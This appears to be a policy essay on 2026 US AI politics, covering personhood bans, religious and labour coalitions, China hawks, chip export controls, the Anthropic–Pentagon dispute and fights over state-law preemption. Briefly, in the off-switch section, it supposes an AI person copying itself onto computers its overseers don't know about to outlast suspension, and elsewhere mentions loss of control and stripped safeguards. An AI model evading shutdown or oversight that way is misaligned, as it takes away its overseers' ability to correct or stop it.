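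The clearest example is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. It defines AI broadly enough to cover any system that can simulate humanlike thinking. A commentary in News From The States points out that under the bill, no scientific finding could establish that an AI is conscious. It suggests narrower rules, such as a ban on contracts that purport to marry someone to a language model. A legislature can repeal its own laws, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it complains that such laws close the question permanently. But because AI systems can't vote, repeal would depend on a majority willing to speak up for them.

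Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon answer the worry about the off-switch. Both belong to the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, a research group that studies AI and legal status, and Alexander co-wrote a September 2026 opinion piece titled "It's Too Early To Ban AI Personhood". In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), they ask what American law would do if some future AI were a natural person. Its right to continue existing would conflict with the human right to protection from catastrophe, and courts have standard ways to balance conflicting rights. Permanent deletion might be unlawful, but they conclude that in almost every dangerous situation the law would allow someone to suspend the system and store its state so that it could run again. The law already treats people in a similar way when it allows officials to quarantine a patient with a deadly infection, even though the patient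 has full human rights.

The legal argument is persuasive, but safety advocates also have a practical worry. A quarantine works because patients are in one place and can't copy themselves. An AI system that already owns property and has signed contracts might be running on computers its overseers don't know about, so even a short delay for a hearing could be too long. Alexander and Simon also rely on continual safety reviews, perhaps by a trusted AI system, but nobody has yet built one that deserves that much trust. They don't recommend building AI persons and describe their proposal as a plan B in case a ban on developing them fails.

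Legislators could meet most of these concerns by keeping companies liable for what their AI does and refusing AI the status of a corporation, without declaring whether it is sentient. Hoel and Aguirre could in principle accept evidence about consciousness, because part of their case rests on how current networks work. A believer who thinks only God can make a person has no reason to wait for that evidence. If human abilities don't make someone a person, a machine with all those abilities still wouldn't be one. The religious objections to transhumanism and to AI personhood are the same on this point.

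That puts some believers at odds with people they would otherwise have reason to like. Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, was a guest when the Vatican presented *Magnifica Humanitas*. Anthropic takes the Church's warnings seriously enough to attend, but it also takes seriously the possibility that its product matters morally.

### People who think AI is conscious

Many members of the public are less sure than Maynard that AI is like a hammer. For *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two-thirds chose a rating above the bottom of the scale, and people who used ChatGPT more often tended to rate it higher. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis et al., 2025) analyzed a larger national survey from 2023. In that survey,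 about one in five American adults thought that some AI was already sentient, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported a ban on developing it.

Both surveys predate the far more capable models of 2026, and people who talk to those models every day may answer differently. The link with use is worth watching, but it doesn't show that using ChatGPT changes people's minds, since people who already find it lifelike may use it more.

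Supporters of a ban on AI personhood currently risk almost nothing, which helps explain the vote of 94 to 2. They would risk more if millions of voters loved an AI companion. Such attachment has already appeared on a smaller scale. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who were attached to it protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. The protesters wanted a product back, and most weren't asking for it to have rights. But someone who believes that a companion can suffer would see an off-switch very differently from a safety advocate who considers it a minimum that companies should provide.

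The same belief could divide families and congregations. The declaration's signatories want to stop AI from supplanting family, friendship and faith communities. A pastor may think a widower's AI companion is doing this, while the widower sees it as the only one who talks to him in the evening. Telling him that it is legally a tool is unlikely to bring him back to church. Evidence about consciousness might help settle the argument, but scientists don't agree on a test, and the companies that sell companions have a financial interest in the answer.

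### Splits among believers

Believers also disagree about AI in ordinary religious life. In April 2024, Catholic Answers, an American group that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot that appeared as a priest called Father Justin. Other Catholics complained, and within days the group removed the character's collar and title. Ordinary churchgoers are often more worried than measured official statements suggest. In a survey of 1,039 evangelicals, 38% viewed AI negatively and 25% positively, and about seven in ten thought it dangerous. Outreach Magazine reported these results under a title that fits them poorly, *Evangelicals View AI with Cautious Optimism, New Study Reveals*.

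Some religious leaders take a different position out of loyalty to President Trump. In *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), an open letter hosted on the Future of Life Institute's website, Johnnie Moore, Samuel Rodriguez and other mostly evangelical leaders called Trump "the AI President" and credited Divine Providence with his position. They wanted AI development to accelerate responsibly and wrote of the AI race, "We must win." They also rejected "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control" and asked for an advisory council that included people of faith.

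A safety organization might well accept the praise for Trump in return for the letter's one sentence about uncontrollable machines. But the letter leaves out what the United States should do if winning the race seems to require building such machines. Pope Leo, by contrast, has called for AI to be disarmed. Kim's positions also appear inconsistent, since he describes regulation as "a guardrail, not a brake" but signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which would be a brake.

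The president's supporters can most easily make demands that require him to give up nothing, such as a personhood ban or protection for children. Supporting state regulation is harder for them, because the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the NAE opposed was part of the House version of Trump's main budget bill. The NAE later prepared to oppose a similar measure in a defense bill, so it has been willing to differ with the president's allies on at least this subject.

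Race, immigration and gender separate conservative believers from many of their progressive allies. *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026), which collects the resolutions proposed for the Southern Baptists' June 2026 meeting, includes none on AI itself. One resolution reaffirmed that only men may be pastors. Another supported lawful deportations and rejected amnesty, though it also condemned racism and nativism and called for humane treatment of migrants. The DAIR Institute, by contrast, puts harm to migrants near the center of its case against AI companies. A Southern Baptist and a DAIR researcher could both support a law against chatbots that manipulate children, but one of them would probably leave the campaign for that law if it also took a position on deportation.

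## National-security hawks and the race with China

Unions, artists and churches mostly want American AI companies to accept more limits, while national-security hawks ask whether each limit would help China. Industry has used that concern to fight regulation at home. But hawks have also backed some of the strictest AI rules in Washington, because they are willing to restrict companies' dealings with Chinese customers.

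### The race argument

The case against slowing down has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will decide which countries have the most military power.
2. China will not stop developing it.
3. Therefore, if the United States slows down, it hands China the lead.

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, summed up the first premise in January 2026. He said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell as many chips as it liked if they were only for war games on an Xbox, but that they were about "the future of military warfare", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Armed forces already use AI. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă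 Claude* (2026). The Pentagon wants an Autonomous Warfare Command by next October, though Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not support it.

These examples show that AI is useful in war, but the premise requires much more. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in the best model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics no longer seem to matter. AI would have to become powerful enough to outweigh all of them, perhaps by doing decades of weapons research in a year. A hawk may well expect that, but would then be accepting much of what safety advocates believe about superintelligence, and would need to explain why the United States would stay in control of it.

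Decent evidence supports the second premise. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily called the idea a move "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But China Daily also complained that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", and Chinese standards officials have acknowledged that AI may go beyond human control. These statements are consistent with a government that would refuse only to stop alone or one that would refuse to stop at all. The hawks' conclusion holds in both cases if America slows down by itself. To argue against a joint halt, they need to show that China would refuse one or cheat.

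How much a slowdown would hurt the United States depends on the size of its lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Chinese models trail American ones by months, so a long pause could erase the lead in models while leaving most of the lead in chips. Amodei wants to protect the lead in chips to allow some caution with models.

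### A system that nobody controls

Safety advocates reply that winning the race is worthless if the winner can't control what it has built. Bauschard asks why, if AI becomes strong enough to overwhelm every other source of power, we should assume that the United States will still control it. Some retired military officers evidently take this seriously, since Admiral Mullen signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

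Suppose an American slowdown would cut the chance of losing control of AI by 10 percentage points but raise the chance of Chinese dominance by 30. Slowing down would then be worthwhile if losing control were more than three times as bad as Chinese dominance. Anyone who thinks losing control means extinction will probably think it is that bad. Hawks have a stronger argument if they dispute the 10-point reduction. If a Chinese company would build the same uncontrollable system a few months later, an American slowdown would hardly reduce the danger.

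That is a good objection to one country slowing down alone, and it is why many safety advocates want an international agreement. Hawks can also answer that a country with a clear lead has time to be careful, while one that is barely ahead will cut corners. Bessent says American laboratories' lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. But a lead makes people safer only if somebody uses part of it to work on safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium on AI development would lose the country its edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report repeated in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Under that policy, the companies would decide how much of the lead to use for safety while also racing each other.

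### Could anyone verify a halt?

Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which few companies can make, and data centers that can use as much electricity as a city. Advocates of an international halt therefore argue that inspectors could count the chips and check how they are used, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.

Hawks have made this more practical, perhaps more than they intended. The Chip Security Act, a bill they support, would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or another way to monitor where they go. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might be infeasible. Shortly before a Senate hearing in December, Nvidia announced it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs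 on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Tracking American chips for American auditors falls far short of verifying a treaty. China would also want to see inside American data centers, and it makes its own chips, which Nvidia's software can't track. Better training methods could also let a country cheat with fewer chips. These worries are reasonable, and they are more serious when the lead is short, because a few months of undetected cheating could reverse it.

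In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue by November on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Nobody put this in a written statement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, and neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Hawks can fairly ask why the two governments would be any more likely to write down and monitor a far bigger promise.

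Some officials would probably oppose a halt even if inspectors could catch every violation. Bessent welcomed the Shenzhen agreement partly because it had "nothing to do with competition", and Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation". Officials who think like this can accept a rule about how armies use AI, but a halt would limit how capable AI becomes.

### Chip export controls in late 2026

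Hawks and safety advocates agree most on chips. In his September essay, Amodei urged Washington to deny China both advanced chips and the machines that make them. He also wanted a tougher line on smugglers and on Chinese companies that use chips in data centers abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Congress and the Commerce Department were already working on nearly the same measures.

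The administration had been moving the other way. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips, one generation behind its Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the money going to the American government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 sales to China.

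David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, opposed Mast's bill to restrict such sales. He endorsed a post arguing that it "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China." Both sides of the chip fight thus claim that their policy would help beat China. Mast's committee backed the bill by 42 votes to 2.

| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
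| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers | A House committee approved it in January; negotiators have put it in the annual defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported AI chips | A House committee approved it in March; also in the defense bill |
| Match Act | Press allies to stop selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China, then apply American controls abroad | Also in the defense bill |
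| Remote-access rule | Require a license for chips going to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | The Commerce Department issued it in November |

The three bills are not yet law, but lawmakers are trying to include them in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Republicans and Democrats sponsor them together, and Hakeem Jeffries, who will become speaker in January, has promised to fight for them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House kept a milder chip measure out of the defense bill. The hawks' arguments were much the same then, so the bills' progress reflects Nvidia's loss of political support at least as much as the merits of the bills.

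The remote-access rule closes a gap that let Chinese developers rent chips they couldn't buy. It applies when a data center anywhere in the world gives a company with a Chinese parent more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch for the figure. It also requires licenses for many advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In an unusual step, the Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads this as a sign that the agencies were split over whether to issue the rule.

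Safety advocates who want a treaty need China to sign it, and these controls could make that harder. Chinese commentators cite the controls as proof that American talk of safety is a cover for containment, and Qi's article in the state-owned Global Times quotes experts who put Amodei and Speaker Johnson in the same camp, though state media have their own reasons for taking this line. The controls could also give the United States something to trade for China's signature. Amodei could accept either result more easily than someone who thinks that only a worldwide halt will prevent extinction.

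### The House report on Chinese models

Hawks in Congress have recently focused on the Chinese AI that Americans already use. On November 20, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on China's open-weight models, which anyone can download. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its flagship model on one from China's Moonshot AI. The chairs compare the spread of these models to that of cheap equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it.

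The chairmen recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want an American alternative, since companies choose Chinese models for good commercial reasons. Uren (2026) notes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that American models can cost up to 30 times as much to use. Uren finds the chairmen's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy" and worries more that China will win the market.

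The chairmen's best evidence is about hacking. In September, an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own. It did so about as well as an American model that had been judged too dangerous to release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity. Five months is close to six, but Zhipu's model is available to everyone, and removing its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing power.

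The same would be true of an American open-weight model. A safety advocate who fears misuse would rather nobody released such a model, while the chairmen would like an American one to be popular. None of their five headline findings is about people losing control of AI.

The two groups are closer on security. The chairmen accuse Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities, and Amodei has made similar accusations. Safety advocates also want AI companies to guard their models because nobody can pause or recall a stolen one. Both groups want the government to test dangerous models, and the chairmen cite federal testing of Zhipu's. But testing a Chinese model for hacking ability places no burden on American companies. Many safety advocates want the government to test American models too, including for deception, and to block the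 release of any that fail.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, one of the AI companies most closely associated with safety, over who should control how the military uses an AI model. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military was already running Claude on classified systems. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the Pentagon would not let a private vendor dictate how it used technology it had acquired.

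Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude. Days later, on February 27, he declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Rita Lin, in California, pointed out that Hegseth had contradicted himself by treating Claude as essential to national security and then as a threat to it. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it.

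A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Both rulings can stand because Hegseth had acted under two laws. The law Lin considered requires the supplier to have a bad motive. The appeals court held that the other requires only a reasonable fear that the product will fail, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

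The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, while other agencies may use it. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The dispute split the security establishment. Hegseth celebrated the appeals ruling, and Eastman's *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026) defends it on a conservative legal blog. But 17 former senior officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, asked the court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that the ban could deny the government some of the best AI while it competes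 with China. The signatories had served under both parties, though the best known worked for Democrats.

The former officials also argue that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get it blacklisted. This is awkward for safety advocates who want the government to have more power over AI. Amodei has asked that the government be able to block risky training, but the same government has punished his company for keeping restrictions. A law could grant the power to block training and forbid such punishment, but its drafters would have to be careful, because officials could describe almost any restriction they disliked as a security risk.

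Ethics scholars have reason to be unhappy with both sides. They have long opposed mass surveillance, so Anthropic was defending a limit that most of them want. But many also object to companies making public decisions in private, and a limit that exists only in a contract lasts only as long as the company wants it to. They could accept the Pentagon's point about vendors and conclude that Congress should ban the surveillance.

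A hawk's best argument is that a commander can't plan around software that may refuse an order halfway through an operation. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do. But it doesn't explain why every other federal agency also had to stop using Claude.

### Why other groups distrust the security argument

Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics. Many people outside the security world already suspected officials of using national security this way. Ethics scholars at DAIR had objected to calling AI development a race. They also study the people governments watch most closely, such as migrants, and those people have little reason to feel safer when the military gets better AI.

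Unions have a more practical complaint, which is that people tend to apply the China argument too broadly. Its careful form concerns the most capable models and the chips that train them. Johnson's version, that companies can regulate themselves, would cover far more. Nurses who want limits on staffing software aren't asking anyone to slow military research, and requiring a hospital to consult them would not make China stronger. Opponents of state AI laws stretch the argument in the same way.

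AP describes building trades leaders repeating the industry's talking point about a critical race with China while they fight limits on data centers, including a statewide moratorium on building them in Maine that the governor eventually vetoed. The argument has more force here, since nobody can train a large model without a data center. It still doesn't show that a particular town must accept one, or that residents should have less say over it.

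On December 3, Trump signed a law that speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects, and presented it as a way to compete with China. In response to public concern about data centers, the law requires new ones to plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply. It also limits who can sue over a project's environmental effects and gives them less time to sue, according to *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026). These limits may make it harder for some communities to block a data center.

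Religious groups are divided over the race with China. Pope Leo's call to "disarm" AI is hard to reconcile with an arms race. Michael Toscano, who runs a conservative technology program for families, has complained that beating China seems to require parents to give up a happier future for their children. But many religious conservatives also dislike Beijing and Big Tech, and chip controls let them oppose both. In *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell 2026), Tim Estes, who founded a company that makes AI for children, describes an alliance between the "pro-family" and national-security wings of Trump's coalition. Senator Josh Hawley, whom Mitchell counts among the hawks, wants to keep American chips from China and opposed Trump's attempt to override state AI laws. A parent who wants stricter chatbot rules can work with a hawk like Hawley much more easily than with one who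 thinks the companies should regulate themselves.

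## Alliances of left and right that held and one that broke

Left and right have formed at least three alliances over AI in American politics since 2025. For example, Senator Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, and Bernie Sanders both fought the attempt to override state AI laws. Two of the alliances have held so far, and the third split within weeks of its launch.

| Alliance | What its members shared | What they left open | Pressure they met |
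|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of federal preemption, 2025 to 2026 | States should keep the power to regulate AI | What an AI law should contain | The president, AI industry money, offers of exemptions |
| Signers of the superintelligence statement (October 2025) and the Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) | A conditional ban on superintelligence, then 33 broad principles | Enforcement, bias, copyright, data centers and China | Very little so far |
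| Humans First, March to April 2026 | One organization and a campaign against AI companies' political money | Trump, surveillance and most other politics | Public accusations from Trump's AI adviser and conservative writers |

### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's main budget bill. This was a form of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws. They added the ban so quietly that most of the opposition formed only after the House had passed the bill. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was there. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, saw that the ban would undo a law protecting children that her legislature had just passed, and the legislature wouldn't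 meet again for two years.

Budget bills have to be about spending and revenue, so the ban's supporters in the Senate tied it to broadband subsidies. States that regulated AI companies heavily would have lost access to $500 million for AI development (*Scalise*, Broadband Breakfast, 2025). Democrats thought the wording would also let the government take back some of the $42.45 billion already in the program.

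The opponents included Sanders and his fellow senator Ed Markey, union leaders, religious conservatives and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the *War Room* podcast. Seventeen Republican governors wrote that they supported Trump's vision of American AI dominance but not a provision that took away their power to protect citizens. In the Senate, Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson broke with their party.

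Ted Cruz, who led the push for the ban, then negotiated a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted a few kinds of law. The deal collapsed after Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the ban altogether, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025.

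That count overstates the opposition to the ban. The two sides were competing for the votes of a handful of Republicans. Mark Beall of the bipartisan AI Policy Network recalled that everyone had realized "the votes weren't there," and the ban's remaining supporters evidently preferred to join the winning side.

The ban's opponents never had to agree on what a good AI law would contain. Paxton wanted Texas to stay a "light touch" state with some protection for children, while Markey wanted rules on discrimination, workplaces and much else. If states kept their powers, Texas and Massachusetts could each pass the law they preferred. The ban's supporters also offered no federal protections to replace the state ones. Adam Thierer of the center-right R Street Institute, quoted in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026), described the main objection as "you can't preempt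 something with nothing."

Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill and with Trump's public support. The alliance reassembled within days. NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* quotes Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, calling the move "an insult to voters" and Bannon complaining that a nail salon worker on Capitol Hill faces more regulation than an AI company. Senators Warren and Markey warned about deepfakes, electricity prices and algorithmic discrimination. In a YouGov poll for the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies, adults opposed preemption by three to one.

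Many of these critics also objected to leaders hiding the measure in the defense bill, which Congress had to pass. That complaint helped the alliance because people could share it whatever they thought of AI. By early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, had given up on including the measure in the defense bill.

Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reports that an AI industry super PAC with about $100 million made Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill, its first target. Bores was not a frontrunner in his congressional primary, and the attack boosted his campaign.

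Trump then bypassed Congress with an executive order on December 11, 2025. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold unspent broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He also promised to propose a federal law that would leave in place state rules on child safety, data centers and government's own use of AI.

Many conservative opponents cared about those subjects, so the exemptions could have drawn them away from allies who wanted laws on discrimination or catastrophic risk. There was little sign of this at first. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeSantis insisted an executive order can't block states, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates. Before Trump signed the order, the White House had also revised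 it in response to a backlash from his own supporters, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*.

The third attempt was cleverer because it would have made parents' groups choose between federal protections they wanted and the state laws their allies were defending. In March 2026 House Republican leaders and the White House hoped to attach preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. Congress had still not passed any preemption law by the end of November.

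The alliance has been less successful outside Congress. The administration was slow to carry out its order, and in May National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* described several of the order's main steps as stalled. But the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and that month Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but senators could not stop them by voting down a ban.

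### Agreeing on a federal law

In June 2026 two members of Congress tried to answer Thierer's objection by offering something in return for preemption. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that would stop states from regulating how companies build AI for three years, though states could still regulate how people use it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) sets out what the public would get:

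- The largest developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage.
- Independent auditors would check every six months whether the companies were following their plans.
- Violations could cost up to $1 million a day each.

An AI safety advocate might well accept that trade. A civil rights group worried about biased hiring software would get no new federal protection from the audits, because they would cover only catastrophic risks. It would keep state laws on how employers use the software but lose the chance of new ones on how developers build it. The draft could therefore have won the safety movement's support with a benefit that civil rights groups would not share, whether or not Obernolte and Trahan intended this.

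The two lawmakers later introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Obernolte, the bill's leading Republican, has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

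People who oppose preemption also disagree about what should replace it. At a Washington panel on December 1, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, said states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He thought even a three-year freeze was too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI." EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Keith (2026) reports both positions in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

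Under Butler's plan, a conservative state that chose light regulation could end up with rules modeled on California's. Paxton and Markey could ignore that possibility while they were both fighting the ban, but not if Congress wrote a national law, and a Democratic Congress is now much more likely to try to write one.

### The statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called only for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The first signers included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and five Nobel laureates.

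The signatories could support the statement for very different reasons. Some expect superintelligence to kill everyone, and others dislike what it would do to workers or how much power it would give a few companies. The statement also lacks a definition of superintelligence precise enough for a court, a way to measure scientific consensus, and a plan for countries that refuse to take part. These gaps will all matter if a government tries to enforce a ban.

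The signers may also disagree about the word "until." A researcher who thinks safety is a technical problem wants a pause that could one day end. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's podcast, calls the attempt to create something greater than the human mind one of the most blasphemous endeavors there is, and a scientific consensus would not remove that objection. But both positions support the same policy as long as there is no such consensus, so the signers can probably put off this argument for years.

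### The meeting in New Orleans

The institute sought a broader alliance in January 2026, when it brought about 90 people to a Marriott in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that nobody knew who else was coming until they arrived. Church leaders sat next to union representatives, and some of the people who had persuaded Sanders to run for president were in the same room as Trump supporters.

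The organizers kept AI companies out. In 2017 the same institute had drawn up 23 principles for AI research at a conference in Asilomar, California, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had endorsed them. All three now run companies racing to build advanced AI. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures program, said that companies' views dominate events like these because of their size and money. Excluding them probably made agreement easier, but also meant that nobody in the room had to explain how a company would carry out the principles.

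At least 94% of the participants approved each principle, but their agreement is less impressive because the institute had chosen the guests. The event page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists about a hundred people, a dozen of them from the institute's own staff. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative research group, sent two people and the American Civil Liberties Union sent one, but most of the rest came from organizations that already campaigned on technology or AI safety.

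The Pro-Human AI Declaration appeared on March 4. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, counts 33 principles under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and making AI companies accountable. The conditional ban on superintelligence is one of the 33.

By now 908 people and 313 organizations have signed, including the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Surprisingly, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman also signed. The institute kept his industry out of the drafting but evidently let him endorse the result.

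The most important group missing from the signers is the AFL-CIO itself. The Future of Life Institute at first listed the federation but had to issue a correction, because only its Tech Institute had signed. The Tech Institute attached its own statement asking for collective bargaining, copyright protection and a role for workers in designing AI. The statement also warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable, and called work "an essential element of human dignity". The Southern Baptists, by contrast, hold that human worth doesn't depend on what anyone contributes. A religious conservative and a union official can both sign a promise to "enhance human dignity" as long as they don't have to agree on what dignity means.

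### Principles that allow rival readings

Some of the principles are specific enough to become law, including the ban on legal personhood for AI. Companies would have to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work and test whether their chatbots increase suicidal thoughts. Executives could face criminal penalties for certain products aimed at children.

Others are much looser, and signers from the left and right could reasonably expect opposite policies from them:

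| Principle | One reading | A rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits of AI should be "shared broadly" | A public fund that distributes AI companies' wealth, as Sanders wants | Growth and good jobs, without new taxes |
| AI monopolies "must be avoided" | Governments break up the largest companies | Governments cut regulation so that small companies can compete |
| Companies must not exploit children | Rules against chatbots that encourage emotional attachment | Age checks, which may require every adult to show identification |
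| AI must not curtail freedom of speech | Limits on AI surveillance that makes people afraid to speak | An end to filters that block conservative opinions |
| Major changes to work and society need "democratic support" | National legislation | Decisions by each state or town |

In the version that the Future of Life Institute issued, the signers commit only to "agree with the spirit" of the principles, not to their exact wording, and the institute alone takes responsibility for the preamble. This let more people sign, but a lawmaker can't easily hold them to any particular clause.

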